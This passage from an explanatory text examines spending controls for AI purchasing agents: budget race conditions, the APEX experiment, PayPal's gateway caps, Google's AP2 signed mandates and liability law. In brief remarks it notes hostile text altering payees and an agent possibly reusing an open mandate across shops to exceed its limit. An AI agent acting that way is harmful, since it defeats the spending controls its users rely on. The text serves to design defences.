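If the system doesn't reserve money for each request, *n* simultaneous requests for *a* euros each can exceed the budget by up to (*n* − 1) × *a*. Three requests for 300 euros can exceed it by up to 600 euros, and 50 requests by up to 14,700. Two copies of the nightly script can cause the same problem. Reasoning agents make it more likely because one agent can start several others to share a task.

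Knight's position limits lacked the equivalent of the reserved term, since they left out orders that exchanges had not yet filled.

### The APEX experiment

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system built to test spending rules for agents that buy access to online services. A program requests data and the server replies with a price. The program pays, receives a signed token that works once, and exchanges it for the data. The policy allowed at most $10 per payment and $100 per day.

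The test requests cost $550 without the policy and $400 with it, a cut of 27.3%. The saving came entirely from two of the six scenarios, which sent 20 and 15 requests per trial at $10 each. In both, the policy let ten requests through and refused the rest. The percentage depends on how many requests the test sent. If the first scenario had sent 40, the same policy would have cut spending by 47%.

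Uddin and colleagues report that 52.8% of legitimate requests succeeded with the policy on. That figure averages the success rates of all six scenarios, including two attack scenarios in which every attempt rightly failed. Across all requests, 60 of 130 succeeded, or 46%. Without the two attack scenarios, 60 of 90 succeeded, or 67%, and the 30 refused requests had all arrived after the day's budget ran out. The policy approved purchases in the order they arrived, regardless of their importance.

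The experiment shows that a simple budget rule works as its formula specifies when a test script sends the requests. It used simulated payments and no language model, so the results do not show how an agent would respond to a refusal. Uddin and colleagues present the budget as an upper bound on losses, but simultaneous requests might exceed it because the check counts only completed payments and has no term for reserved funds. They acknowledge that their single database does not reproduce the competition between requests in a larger system.

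### Budgets for model use

A reasoning agent can run up a bill without paying anyone outside the firm. If it keeps searching for a delivery note that does not exist, each search adds another model call. The cost also grows faster than the number of calls, because the harness normally sends the whole history with each call.

Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens to the history. After *n* rounds, the model has read a total of

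2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens

The total is 110,000 tokens after ten rounds and 10.1 million after 100. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the cost rises from 33 cents to about $30, or about 92 times as much for ten times as many rounds. Providers discount repeated text, but a loop can still become expensive overnight. A script can get stuck in a loop too, though each pass usually costs very little unless it rents machines or calls a paid service.

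The harness can stop a loop by enforcing a maximum number of rounds and a budget for each task. A gateway between the agents and the model providers can track spending across a whole company. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the payments company PayPal. By September 2026, the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and handled about 200 billion tokens a day.

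PayPal's gateway records each person's spending on each model by day, week and month. Administrators can set caps for all models or only some, so a developer who uses up the budget for an expensive model can continue with a cheaper one. The monthly cap must be higher than the weekly cap, and the weekly cap higher than the daily cap. Business units can set their own caps within limits fixed by the platform's administrators. Under a typical rule, the gateway emails the user at 90% of a cap and blocks further requests at 100%.

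With nested caps of, say, $40 a day, $120 a week and $300 a month, a developer can have one expensive day but can't repeat it all week. The daily cap stops a runaway loop within hours, and the monthly cap keeps the total within the company's budget.

The gateway adds a call's cost to the totals after the model has answered. Suppose the developer has spent $35 today and $118 this week. The next call goes ahead because neither total has reached its cap. If the call costs $6, the totals rise to $41 and $124, both over their caps. The overshoot grows with the number of calls already running, and Sasidharan and colleagues don't describe reserving money before each call to prevent it.

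A firm that needs a strict cap can reserve the most a call could cost before making it. At assumed prices of $3 per million prompt tokens and $15 per million answer tokens, a call with a 20,000-token prompt and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens could cost 12 cents. If the answer has only 1,000 tokens, the call costs 7.5 cents and the gateway releases the other 4.5. A small overshoot may be easier to accept than the extra work of reserving money for calls this cheap, but not for payments to suppliers.

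PayPal's personal caps apply to developers and to people who use agents through other internal platforms. They do not cover business applications that call models under their own identity. They would not cover the dispute agent whenever it worked through the queue unprompted, so the agent would need its own budget. PayPal also has *workflow budgets*, which cap one workflow's total spending across all its users. The limit is part of a signed token, so a platform cannot raise it during the run.

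New caps first run in a trial mode, in which the gateway calculates whom it would have blocked but lets the requests through. Without the trial, a new cap could block people as soon as it started, because it counts money already spent in the current period. Sasidharan and colleagues do not report how much money the caps saved or how often they blocked useful work.

### Purchases within budget

Spending limits restrict amounts and payees, so they don't prevent an agent from buying the wrong thing. Hostile text can change a payee, as in the email with false bank details, and a list of approved payees stops most attempts of this kind. No list or cap would have prevented the purchase of the unwanted 25-dollar lounge pass in Yan's study of user supervision, because the price was ordinary and the seller was genuine.

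Suppose Anna Weber asks a purchasing agent to buy toner for the office printer for at most 100 euros. The agent buys a 90-euro cartridge from an approved shop, but it fits a different printer. A script that reorders a fixed product number would not make this mistake, but it would keep ordering toner after the office sold the printer. The office can reduce the agent's risk by limiting it to a catalogue of items known to fit, or to shops that accept returns.

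*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to agents that handle money, describes a related problem with trades. Agents built on similar models may react to the same news in the same way and together cause a crash, even if each stays within its own limit. The survey therefore recommends automatic stops for whole portfolios and markets in addition to limits on each agent.

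### Signed payment instructions

Some payment companies want agents to carry proof of what the buyer agreed to. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, defines such a proof for online purchases. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps of a purchase that the buyer approves in person:

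1. The agent puts together a basket with the shop, and the shop signs it.
2. The agent drafts two *mandates*. The checkout mandate covers what the buyer is purchasing, and the payment mandate covers how much to pay and with which card. Each contains a fingerprint of the shop's signed basket, so neither works for a different one.
3. A *trusted surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows both mandates to the buyer, who signs them.
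4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the *credential provider*, such as the buyer's digital wallet. The provider checks it and returns a credential for this payment.
5. The agent gives the credential and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed and has its payment processor collect the money.
6. The agent receives a signed receipt for the basket and another for the payment.

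According to the documentation for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that works with AP2, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

If the buyer will be away, steps 2 and 3 happen in advance. The buyer signs *open* mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished basket. The payments company Eco gives allowed shops and acceptable items as examples of such conditions. The open mandates also specify the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase with its own key. The shop and the credential provider then use ordinary code to check that the purchase meets every condition.

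An open mandate raises the same problem as a shared budget. If Weber's agent showed its 100-euro mandate to three shops at once, each shop would find its purchase within the limit. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker that might break this rule, so the credential provider would have to keep its own count, with a reservation for every payment in progress.

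Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online comparison of agent payment schemes, the agent signs the messages it sends to a shop's server so that the shop can confirm which agent is calling. AP2's mandates, by contrast, establish what the buyer authorised. A shop could use both, since a genuine agent can still exceed its instructions.

Neither scheme suits the invoice office's main work. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the first version supports cards and similar methods, and bank transfers will follow. Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted implementation in early 2026.

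### What a signature proves

Weber signed an open mandate for toner at no more than 100 euros from an approved shop, and the agent bought toner for 90 euros from such a shop. Every signature is valid and every condition is met, but the mandate proves only that Weber accepted those conditions, not that she wanted this cartridge. The phrase "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" in AP2's documentation is therefore too strong.

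Some wishes are also hard to express as conditions. One example in the documentation asks for two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. Software can check the number and the price, but someone has to turn "near" into a list of seating blocks before software can check that too. If the agent writes the list and gets it wrong, the buyer must notice the mistake before signing, and the earlier evidence on approvals suggests many people would not.

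AP2 reduces this risk by requiring the agent to first repeat its understanding of the task back to the buyer. It also lets a shop that is unsure whether it can meet the request insist that the buyer return and confirm.

AP2 also accepts mandates signed by a trusted agent provider instead of the buyer. Proof that Weber agreed then depends on the provider's account and its records of what she saw.

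Signed mandates are still much better evidence than an ordinary card payment, which shows only that someone used the card. They can show that an agent changed the basket after approval or paid a shop the buyer had excluded. Mao and colleagues note that an agent may also reason correctly and then fill in the wrong amount or unit, and a check against a separate statement of the buyer's intent can catch some of these errors. For the nightly script, a signed mandate for each payment would add little, because the approved code already specifies exactly which payments the firm intends.

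### Who bears the loss

The AP2 specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope, so it does not determine who pays for a mistake. The documentation describes AP2 only as a source of evidence to help payment networks assign responsibility, and lists the buyer, the agent's developer, the shop and the card issuer among the parties who might be accountable. For now, ordinary payment law and contracts determine who pays, depending mostly on whether the payer authorised the payment.

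In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive normally requires a bank to refund a payment that the payer did not authorise. A record that someone used the payer's credentials does not necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment. A business customer can agree with its bank to give up some of these protections, including the rule on proof.

In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. It does not cover transfers by someone the consumer gave access to the account, unless the consumer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. How this exception applies to software agents is unsettled. Business transfers come under state laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the firm and the bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in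 good faith, the firm usually bears the loss.

These rules give the invoice office little protection. If the dispute agent pays a forged claim with a valid token and Weber's approval, the bank will almost certainly treat the payment as authorised. The firm can pursue whoever received the money, if it can find them. The same applies to payments made by the nightly script, and Knight also bore the loss on trades that nobody at the firm had wanted. A contract with the agent's developer could shift part of the cost, but software suppliers commonly limit their liability, often to the fees the customer has paid.
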